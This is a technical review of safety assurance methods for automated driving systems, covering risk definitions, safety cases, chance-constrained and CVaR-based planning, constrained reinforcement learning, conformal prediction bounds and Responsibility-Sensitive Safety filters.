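# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles and transport systems: statistical, optimisation and machine learning methods

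## What an automated driving system is and what it can mean to guarantee its safety

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human driver, within stated conditions. Driverless taxis use one, and a few carmakers have sold private cars that can drive themselves in slow motorway traffic and then return control to the driver. Safety assurance means making the system safe and producing evidence of how safe it is. For older vehicle technology, engineers could do much of this by specifying what each part must do and testing whether it did. Most methods in this field address two difficulties with doing the same for an ADS. It relies on neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules, and it drives on public roads, where nobody can list in advance everything that may happen.

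### Automation levels and the operational design domain

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels by how much the human must still do. At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 car controls either steering or speed and a Level 2 car controls both, but at both levels the driver must watch the road throughout. From Level 3 upwards the system monitors the road, although a Level 3 driver must take over on request. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop if nobody responds. Nobody has built a Level 5 system, which would drive anywhere.

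The term ADS covers Levels 3 to 5. Under a rule on driver assistance published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only an ADS may let the driver disengage, because only an ADS can manage every situation reasonably expected in its operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. An ODD can be very narrow. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes BMW's first Level 3 system, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

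The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the safety problem more than the numbering suggests. Werling and colleagues use the example of a lane-keeping assistant. A driver could not control a violent steering movement even with both hands on the wheel, so engineers cap the steering force, which requires no complicated perception. The driver can correct the gentler errors that remain, and an acceptable rate for these might be one failure in 1,000 hours, which a carmaker can demonstrate by driving. Without an attentive driver, safety depends entirely on the components that detect danger and react to it.

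Someone must also keep the vehicle inside its ODD. Pilots and drivers have traditionally done this by judgement, for instance by not setting out in a storm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that in a driverless car this duty becomes part of the system's safety, which must also cover sudden changes in conditions that put the vehicle outside its ODD before it can stop.

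### From sensor data to motion

The traditional design is a pipeline. Perception turns camera images, radar returns and lidar (laser range) measurements into a description of the surroundings that identifies objects, such as lorries and cyclists, and gives their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed for the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose safety is in question. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

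Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the appeal of this arrangement to its clear division of labour. Each module has its own objective, and engineers can usually tell which one failed. The weak points are the connections between modules, since developers may tune a perception module to score well on detection when the planner needs something else from it. Koopman and Widen recount a robotaxi crash that shows how this can go wrong. The vehicle was following an articulated bus and detected both halves, but its tracking software discarded the rear half in favour of the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the rear half.

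An end-to-end system replaces some or all of these modules with a model trained as a whole. In early versions, a single network took in a camera image and output a steering command. Guan and colleagues point out that the term has since widened. UniAD, an influential design, still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers train them together to improve the final plan. A system with intermediate parts can therefore still count as end-to-end if those parts have been optimised jointly for driving.

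The newest variety adds language. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

where $x$ is the input at time $t$ (images, lidar points, the vehicle's own speed, perhaps a written instruction), $F$ is a large model trained on both images and text, and $H$ is an output stage that turns the model's internal representation into an action $a_t$. The action may be a list of future positions, a speed and curvature profile, direct pedal and steering commands, or text that other software converts into motion. In a single-system design this model drives. In a dual-system design it works slowly in the background and passes guidance to a separate, faster planner, which can enforce physical and safety limits.

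Hu and colleagues present language as a remedy for the opacity of earlier end-to-end models. However, a network's output of a sensible reason for braking does not show that the reason caused the braking. Guan and colleagues note that earlier surveys of such models paid little attention to whether language improves the driving or only the explanations. The dual-system design has a more tangible advantage for assurance because it keeps a conventional component whose limits engineers can check.

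### Scenarios and distribution shift

Engineers test these systems in scenarios, which are described sequences of traffic events. A simple running example is a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane enters the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it. The ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a motorway and the other car at 20 m/s, so the gap between them closes at 5 m/s. If neither car changes speed, a gap of 20 m at the moment of entry leaves four seconds before contact, and a gap of 6 m leaves 1.2 seconds.

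The gap is left unspecified here because it varies in real traffic, and most of the danger comes from small gaps. The traffic distribution gives the probability of each gap and of everything else that can happen. A crash probability always depends on such a distribution, so the same software may be much safer on a motorway where drivers leave 40 m than on one where they leave 10 m.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the data used to build or test a system and those it meets in use. A new city or snow can cause it. A learned driver can also cause it through its own mistakes, as Guan and colleagues explain. People seldom drive with two wheels over the lane marking, so a network trained to imitate them sees few examples of how to recover from there. Once a small error puts the vehicle in that position, the network is operating in conditions its training data barely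 covers, so its next error tends to be larger, and the errors compound. The developers of one early system, ChauffeurNet, responded by adding artificially disturbed positions to the training data.

Such failures are easy to miss in testing. The easiest test to run, open-loop evaluation, compares the planned path with the path a human took in a recording. The recording does not change when the plan is bad, so the vehicle never ends up in the awkward position its plan would have created.

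### Why testing against a specification falls short

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, concerns malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended. This approach works well for a brake controller, but Werling and colleagues describe two ways it fails for an ADS.

The specification may be incomplete. If it does not require the car to slow for potholes, hitting one at full speed does not count as a malfunction, and no test will flag it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the analysis to incomplete specifications and to the technical limits of sensors and software. But engineers still have to find the gaps, and new unforeseen situations can always arise on an open road.

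The other difficulty is that a system may not always meet a requirement, even a complete one. For example, a requirement might say that the system shall detect any pedestrian within 50 m, with a position error of at most 1 m. Werling and colleagues state that no current perception system meets this with probability 1. Enough testing will always reveal violations. Engineers can fix ordinary software by correcting the faulty line. Retraining a neural network can reduce its failures, but some new mixture of lighting, clothing and background may still cause one. It is therefore more useful to ask how often the system fails and whether the rest of the design can tolerate the failure.

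Their example of such a design has three sensors, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. To allow for the uncertainty in such small counts, they estimate the miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Testing the finished car as a black box would require about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data.

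That saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the camera, lidar and radar work on different physical principles. But if heavy rain blinded all three in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure probability would be about ten times the calculated one, and 1,000 encounters would probably include no such case.

### Risk and the weight of rare events

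Engineers usually define risk as the frequency of harm combined with its severity. In the simplest version one multiplies the two for each kind of event and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i f_i \, s_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of event $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has ten scrapes per million miles, each with a severity of 1, and one fatal crash per 100 million miles, with a severity of 10,000. Per million miles, scrapes contribute 10 units of risk and fatal crashes contribute 100. Fatal crashes therefore make up about nine tenths of the total, although they are a thousand times rarer. A test of one million miles would produce about ten scrapes and, with a probability of 99%, no fatal crash. Ordinary driving thus gives much more information about scrapes than about the fatal crashes that make up most of the risk.

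Choosing severities and deciding what counts as harm are both value judgements. ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, also includes damage to property and the environment. Some cases are hard to classify even under the broader definition. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents in which, according to the San Francisco fire department, robotaxis interfered with emergency work. Often the vehicle had stopped, which lowers its own crash risk but may delay an ambulance.

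Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after all safety measures. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, observe that developers could reduce it further by making vehicles drive more cautiously, but the vehicles would then provide less of the mobility that people wanted from them. They also find passages in German regulation that, taken literally, require operation without any hazard to life, which no vehicle could achieve.

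### Two standards of "safe enough"

One standard for safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 26262 defines as risk that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Under this definition, people can object to a particular behaviour or an unfair distribution of harm whatever the overall crash rate, but developers have no numerical target.

The other standard, known in the industry as positive risk balance, requires a lower average risk than that of human drivers. If the fleet meets this standard and its mileage replaces human driving, total harm falls. But an average does not show how risk is distributed. In a hypothetical city, for example, human drivers and an ADS fleet cover the same streets at the same times.

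| Serious injuries per 100 million miles (invented) | Human drivers | ADS fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The fleet cuts serious injuries by 30%, so it comfortably passes the test of average risk. But it injures 50% more pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do, perhaps because its sensors perform poorly at night. Koopman and Widen call this shifting of risk from people in cars to other road users "risk transfer", and it is one of their main reasons for rejecting average risk as the sole criterion. They add that the US road safety regulator has historically looked for specific defects rather than judging net benefit. One recall, for example, concerned a system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

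Regulators have come to combine the two standards. Nolte and colleagues note that UN and EU rules define a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 require both the absence of unreasonable risk and performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver.

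### What kind of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers several different things in this field. The cut-in shows how far apart they are (the figures are again invented).

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For example, if the other car holds 20 m/s after it moves in, and the ego vehicle starts braking within 0.5 s at 5 m/s² or more, the gap shrinks by at most 2.5 m during the delay. Braking then removes the 5 m/s speed difference in at most one second, during which the gap shrinks by at most another 2.5 m. Under these assumptions, every cut-in with a gap above 5 m ends without contact. This conclusion no longer holds on an icy road or behind a driver who cuts in and then brakes, and the proof does not show how often such cases occur.

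Other methods give a bound that holds with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past prediction errors to set an error bound. It can guarantee that the predicted position of a nearby car is within 2 m of the true one in at least 95% of cases, provided that new cases resemble the past ones. The 95% is an average over all traffic. If cut-ins make up 2% of cases, the predictions could be off by more than 2 m in every cut-in and the guarantee could still hold.

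A crash rate estimated from data comes with a confidence interval. If engineers simulate 10,000 cut-ins, with gaps drawn from the traffic distribution, and count three collisions, the estimated rate is 3 per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. The interval accounts for random variation in the sample, but not for errors such as unrealistic brakes in the simulator or a traffic distribution from the wrong country.

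Finally, one can compare that rate with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers under comparable conditions. If people crash in 6 of 10,000 such cut-ins, the ADS's estimated crash rate is half the human rate, but the data do not establish that the ADS is safer, because 6 lies inside the interval. The benchmark is also uncertain, and disagreements over which conditions are "comparable" can change it substantially.

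None of these is enough on its own to justify putting a vehicle on the road. Developers therefore assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe twelve criteria that their employer, the robotaxi company Waymo, uses to approve a release. One compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark. Separate criteria cover high-severity events and vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, so a good average is not enough for approval. Favarò and colleagues see no need to choose between average risk and correct behaviour in individual events, and require evidence of both.

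They also concede that nobody can currently combine all the sources of risk into one figure. People have to weigh the pieces of evidence against each other, and the paper leaves out the numerical targets that would let an outsider repeat the weighing. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build a safety case. Under UL 4600, as Koopman and Widen point out, whoever writes a safety case defines what "safe" means in it, so two companies can present well-supported cases that claim different things.

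## Planning and training with limits on the chance of harm

A planner chooses the ego vehicle's path by solving an optimisation problem, and developers can build safety into that problem in two ways. They can add a penalty for danger to the objective that the planner minimises, but the planner may then choose a more dangerous plan if it saves enough time. They can instead add a constraint that excludes every plan above a fixed level of danger, however quick or comfortable it is. To use a constraint, developers have to decide how to measure danger and where to get probabilities for what other road users will do.

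### Collision probability as a constraint

Much of this work uses model predictive control (MPC). Several times a second, the planner searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands with the lowest cost over the next few seconds. The vehicle carries out only the first command, and the planner then solves the problem again with fresh sensor data. In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} J(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t), \quad P(\text{collision at step } t)\le\delta \ \text{ for every } t$$

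Here $u_t$ is the command at step $t$, $x_t$ is the vehicle's position, heading and speed, $f$ is a model of how the vehicle moves, and $J$ is the cost. The last condition is a chance constraint. It allows a small collision probability $\delta$ because the alternative is to guard against every motion another driver could make, which *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes as excessively conservative. Any car in the next lane could swerve, so a planner with $\delta=0$ might never overtake.

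Computing a collision probability exactly is usually too slow for a moving car, so planners use approximations. In the cut-in example, again with invented figures, the ego vehicle must keep a gap of at least 2 m, and the error in predicting the other car's position two seconds ahead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 m. Only 1% of errors exceed 2.33 standard deviations (3.5 m) in the dangerous direction. For $\delta=1\%$ the planner therefore needs a predicted gap of at least 5.5 m, which is an ordinary constraint with no probability in it. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) uses this conversion for overtaking, with a normal distribution for the human driver's acceleration.

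The result depends on the normal distribution being right. If 3% of drivers brake hard after cutting in and end up 4 m behind their predicted position, the gap will be too small at least 3% of the time, three times the permitted rate.

The period that $\delta$ covers also matters. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the collision probability at each time step. With a limit of 1% per step, the probability of a collision during a 20-step manoeuvre could be as high as 20%.

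### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits the probability of harm but does not account for its severity. For example, a planner might have two ways past a row of parked cars. Plan A is slow but passes close to the cars and may clip a mirror. Plan B is faster and has a very small chance of hitting someone who steps out.

| Invented figures | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 10% | 0.1% |
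| Severity if it happens | 1 | 100 |
| Average harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 2 |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of cases | 1 | 10 |

The two plans have the same average harm. A chance constraint that limits the probability of any harm to 5% would reject the plan that risks clipping a mirror and accept plan B, which puts the pedestrian at risk. The last two rows show the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, and by this measure plan B is worse. The worst 5% of cases for plan B include the 0.1% with a loss of 100, and the rest have no loss, so the average is $0.1/5 \times 100 = 2$.

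For a loss $L$ and a confidence level $\alpha$ (0.95 for the worst 5%), the definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_z \left\{ z+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-z,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

The best $z$ is the value at risk, the threshold that losses exceed in at most 5% of cases. As *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2023) points out, a chance constraint bounds only this threshold, so the losses beyond it can be of any size.

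In collision avoidance, $L$ is often the shortfall in clearance, which is the required gap minus the actual gap. Requiring the CVaR of the shortfall to be at most zero guarantees that the gap is too small in at most 5% of cases, because if more than 5% of cases had a positive shortfall, the worst 5% would have a positive average. Every plan that meets the CVaR constraint therefore also meets the chance constraint, but some plans meet only the chance constraint. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) uses CVaR partly because it guarantees that the chance constraint is met and partly because it makes the set of permitted plans convex, which lets a solver search it efficiently.

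All of these calculations need a probability distribution, and the planner usually has only a sample of predicted positions. Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the estimated distribution $\hat P$ with the worst one in its neighbourhood:

$$\max_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P)\le r} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{Q}(L)\le 0$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ is the average distance one would have to move the probability in $\hat P$ to turn it into $Q$, and the radius $r$ depends on the sample size and the desired confidence. Even a radius of $0.1$ m can force the planner to leave 2 m of extra clearance, because the worst distribution can have the most dangerous 5% of cases 2 m closer and the rest unchanged ($0.05\times 2=0.1$). *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) criticises the common practice of choosing a radius large enough for any plausible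 error, because this leaves the planner with few feasible plans. It instead adjusts the radius according to how accurate the behaviour model has been.

### Training a driving policy under a cost limit

MPC imposes its constraints while the car is driving. Reinforcement learning can impose them earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) by trial and error, usually in simulation, and the training algorithm reinforces actions that lead to high reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 for each step spent too close to another vehicle. The problem becomes

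$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost under policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two policies, one with reward 90 and cost 12 and the other with reward 70 and cost 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first, but only the second meets a limit of 8.

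The most common solution, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is the Lagrangian method. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise $J_r-\lambda J_c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of cost, and regularly updates that price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

With a cost limit of 8 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, a policy with cost 12 raises the penalty weight by 0.4, and one with cost 5 lowers it by 0.3. A fixed penalty for collisions doesn't adjust in this way, so if the developers set it too low, the policy learns to drive faster even when this causes collisions.

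The limit applies to the average cost over trips, so a policy that incurs no cost on 99 trips and a cost of 800 on the hundredth meets a limit of 8. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) sets out a variant that gives each state $s$ its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, so that low cost on empty roads cannot offset high cost at junctions. But this variant still limits only the expected future cost from each state, so a single trip can incur a high cost.

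The limit also does not hold during training, because the penalty on unsafe behaviour rises only after that behaviour has exceeded the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured this in three simulated car tasks. With the plain Lagrangian update, the violation rates during training were 90%, 47% and 81%. An update rule from control engineering that corrects for disturbances reduced them to 50%, 21% and 47%, which is still too high for training outside a simulator.

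Results for trained policies are better but uneven. *DRIVE* (2025) compared four methods, including constrained policy optimisation, on inD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at German junctions. Constrained policy optimisation restricts each training update so that estimated constraint violations stay within the limit. It violated the collision constraint in 0.00% of cases on one track and 3.45% on another. On the second track, violation rates for the four methods ranged from 3.28% to 3.83%, so constrained policy optimisation showed no visible advantage there.

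The choice of constraints can also cause harm. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate an expert while limiting total acceleration. The policy respected the limit but hit pedestrians more often than the expert had, because it could not brake hard enough. It had no collisions when trained with an added pedestrian constraint that took priority over the acceleration limit.

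### Error bounds from past predictions

Planners that use conformal prediction do not need to assume a distribution for other people's movements. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combined it with model predictive control (MPC), and most later work on the combination builds on that paper.

The method starts with any trained predictor, for example a neural network that forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers run it on $k$ recorded trajectories that played no part in its training and measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. These distances are the calibration errors $R_1,\dots,R_k$. Let $R_0$ be the error on the next, unseen trajectory. If the $k+1$ errors are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is as likely as any other, $R_0$ has an equal chance of being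 the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The probability that it is among the $p$ smallest is then $p/(k+1)$. Writing $R_{(p)}$ for the $p$-th smallest calibration error, this gives

$$P\big(R_0\le R_{(p)}\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta \qquad \text{with} \qquad p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration errors and a miss rate of 5%, $p=200\times 0.95=190$, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. The derivation makes no use of how the predictor works or how accurate it is. A poor predictor has larger errors and gets a larger bound, which is equally valid.

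The 95% coverage (the share of new cases within the bound) is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over traffic. Coverage varies between sets of 199 errors with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an unlucky set might give 92%.

A planner needs bounds for many moments at once. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted miss rate equally among the time steps, so 5% over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step. The probability of a miss at one or more steps is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays within 5% even if errors at different steps are related. But this takes more data. With 199 calibration errors, $p=\lceil 200\times 0.9975\rceil=200$, and there is no 200th error, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires $(k+1)\times 0.0025\ge 1$, or at least 399 calibration errors. With 399, the bound at each step is the largest error for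 that step, so one unusual trajectory can determine it.

Later papers often avoid the division by scoring each trajectory by its largest error over all time steps, after scaling the errors so that predictions far ahead in time do not dominate. A finite bound at a 5% miss rate then requires only 19 calibration trajectories, although the scaling factors have to come from separate data.

### From the error bound to a safe plan

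The planner uses the bound to enlarge obstacles. If the car must stay at least $\varepsilon$ from a pedestrian, and the predicted position is within $C$ of the true one, the planner keeps the car at least $\varepsilon+C$ from the predicted position. The true position can be closer by at most $C$, so the actual distance is at least $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1$ m and bounds of 0.5 m for one second ahead and 2 m for three seconds ahead, the planner treats the pedestrian as a circle with a radius of 1.5 m at one second and 3 m at three seconds. The planner repeats the calculation at every step, so the circle shrinks as the car approaches.

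Lindemann and colleagues prove that the car keeps its distance throughout a trip with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step, that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and that the car's own movements do not change this distribution.

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car crossing a junction among four pedestrians. They aimed for the car to violate the safety distance in at most 5% of runs, and it did so in one of 100. However, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate extends to about 5.4%, which is above the target. The experiment supports the method as an engineering design but does not test the guarantee, because the researchers departed from the theorem in three ways. They let the planner relax the distance constraint when it could find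 no other solution, since their vehicle model did not quite match the simulator's. They also used the smallest of the bounds computed at different times, and they divided the miss rate over 30 steps although the trip had 60.

### When calibration data stop resembling traffic

The proof depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which researchers can break simply by handling data carelessly. Successive moments in one drive resemble each other, so a thousand moments from ten drives are not a thousand exchangeable cases. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) deals with this by taking only one planning decision from each of 300 real drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It also measures the clearance to every recorded road user, including those the predictor left out, so an overlooked cyclist counts as an error.

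Distribution shift breaks the assumption too. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows this on nuScenes, a real driving dataset, with a simple predictor that assumes constant speed and heading. Bounds calibrated for 90% coverage on vehicles driving straight achieved 66.9% coverage on turning vehicles. A version that accounted for the shift raised this to 90.5%.

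Other people's reactions are a harder problem because the planner itself causes the shift. Suppose engineers calibrate the bounds while the ego vehicle follows other cars closely, then install a planner that uses those bounds. The new planner keeps larger gaps, so more drivers cut in, and the prediction errors measured earlier no longer reflect how drivers behave. Recalibrating changes the bounds and therefore the gaps, so drivers' behaviour changes again.

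In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured the effect in simulations where every vehicle reacts to the others. They compared a single calibration with repeated rounds of driving, collecting new data, retraining the predictor and recalibrating. The permitted miss rate was 15% with two vehicles and 10% with three.

| | Predictions outside the bound | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely | Mean time of successful runs |
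|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no bound | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.1 s |
| Two vehicles, one calibration | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s |
| Two vehicles, repeated | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.8 s |
| Three vehicles, no bound | – | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Three vehicles, one calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| Three vehicles, repeated | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

Calibrating only once made the bounds far too large with two vehicles, and the ego vehicle sometimes came to a standstill. With three vehicles the bounds were too small, and the predictions missed four times as often as permitted. Yet even these faulty bounds prevented most collisions, so a planner can have a good collision record while its stated guarantee is false. Repeated calibration met the target in both cases, but travel times were 12% longer than without bounds for two vehicles and 36% longer for three.

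The repeated procedure gives a guarantee only once the bounds have settled, and they may not settle. When Binny and Dixit recalibrated without retraining in the three-vehicle case, the bounds began to change again if they continued for long enough. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, seek a guarantee for every round. If $q$ is the bound calibrated under the old plan, the bound for the new plan is

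$$r_{\text{new}}=q+\beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

where the last factor is the largest change in the car's commands and $\beta$ limits how far people's paths can shift in response to such a change. In their simulation of a car and a pedestrian with a 90% target, bounds from a single calibration had a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. The robust bounds settled at about 0.78 and kept to the target. The extra caution was thus a 44% larger radius, and the car took a more costly path. The weak point is $\beta$. In the simulation the researchers wrote the rule by which the pedestrian reacts, but nobody has such a rule for real pedestrians. An estimate of $\beta$ from data can stand in for it, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate.

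### Adjusting the bound on the road

Another approach is to adjust the bound while driving. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use the rule

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma\,(\delta-e_t)$$

where $\delta$ is the target miss rate, $\delta_t$ is the rate used to calculate the current bound, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5% and a learning rate $\gamma$ of 0.01, a miss lowers $\delta_t$ by 0.0095, which enlarges the next bound, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two effects balance when one prediction in 20 misses. This works without exchangeability, and other road users may react however they like.

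In return, the guarantee covers only the average over time, and only for predictions one step ahead. The average coverage over $T$ steps can fall short of the target by up to $(\delta_0+\gamma)/(T\gamma)$, where $\delta_0$ is the starting value of $\delta_t$. If $\delta_0$ is also 5%, the shortfall is at most $6/T$, which is one percentage point over 600 steps but 30 points over 20 steps. As with an average over all traffic, the misses could all occur in cut-ins. *CoCoNav* (2026), a navigation method for robots in crowds, uses a more elaborate update, but its guarantee also concerns the long-run miss rate.

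Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, aim for a guarantee that covers each whole trip. They add a margin to the conformal bound so that it holds for every error distribution within a distance $r$ of the calibration distribution. Covering all possible traffic this way would require a very large margin, so they train a generative network to produce synthetic prediction errors for the conditions the car currently observes, such as traffic density. The distance $r$ then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic and real errors.

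In ten simulated environments with progressively larger shifts, this method met its 90% coverage target every time, while the Lindemann method lost coverage. Solving the MPC problem alone took about 42 milliseconds per step. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, the total stayed under half a second, which Rahaman and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But their simulation advances in steps of an eighth of a second, and a car at 25 m/s travels 12.5 m in half a second. The method also needs some data from similar conditions to estimate $r$, and they leave shifts caused by reactions to the ego vehicle for future work.

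Larger margins also make it more likely that the planner finds no acceptable plan. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measured this trade-off for uncertainty about the vehicle's own motion. As the required coverage rose from 30% to 90%, the planner found a plan less often, but the share of plans that the simulated vehicle completed rose from about 80% to 100%. A car on a motorway cannot wait until a plan exists, as a robot can, and the proofs for conformal MPC do not cover the moments when the problem has no solution. For those moments the car needs a fallback that does not depend on the planner, such as a safety filter that can trigger emergency braking.

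## Rules and filters that block unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the planner and the vehicle's controls. It checks each proposed action against a safety condition and replaces any that fails with another, such as braking. The planner can then be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, because the safety guarantee depends on the filter, which is simple enough for engineers to analyse. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture for control systems, which paired a high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable backup. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters still work as switches that intervene only when the safety margin is at or below a threshold.

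Bansal and colleagues prove a safety theorem for such designs under three assumptions. The first is that the filter never approves an action that breaks the safety condition. The second is that the vehicle starts in a set of states (positions and speeds) from which the filter always has a safe action that keeps the vehicle in the set. The third is that the vehicle stays within the conditions for which engineers analysed the filter. For the guarantee to last a whole trip, the safety condition must also exclude any action that leads out of the set, even if it causes no immediate harm. Methods differ mainly in how they find the set.

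### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Its best-known rule uses school physics to set the gap a car must keep to the car ahead.

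Suppose the front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes as hard as $B$ until it stops. It covers $v_f^2/2B$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, takes a response time $\rho$ to react and in the worst case accelerates at $a$ during that time. It covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r+\rho a$. From then on it brakes at a rate of at least $b$, which takes another $(v_r+\rho a)^2/2b$. Because the front car brakes harder than the rear one, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car therefore avoids contact if the initial gap exceeds

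$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right]_+$$

where the bracket means zero if the result is negative.

In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s. Suppose the ego vehicle takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the ego vehicle covers 12.75 m while responding and 84.5 m while braking, and the front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is about 72 m. If the ego vehicle is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the distance falls to about 44 m. In the earlier proof, a gap of 5 m was enough for the same cut-in only because the proof assumed that the other car would hold its speed.

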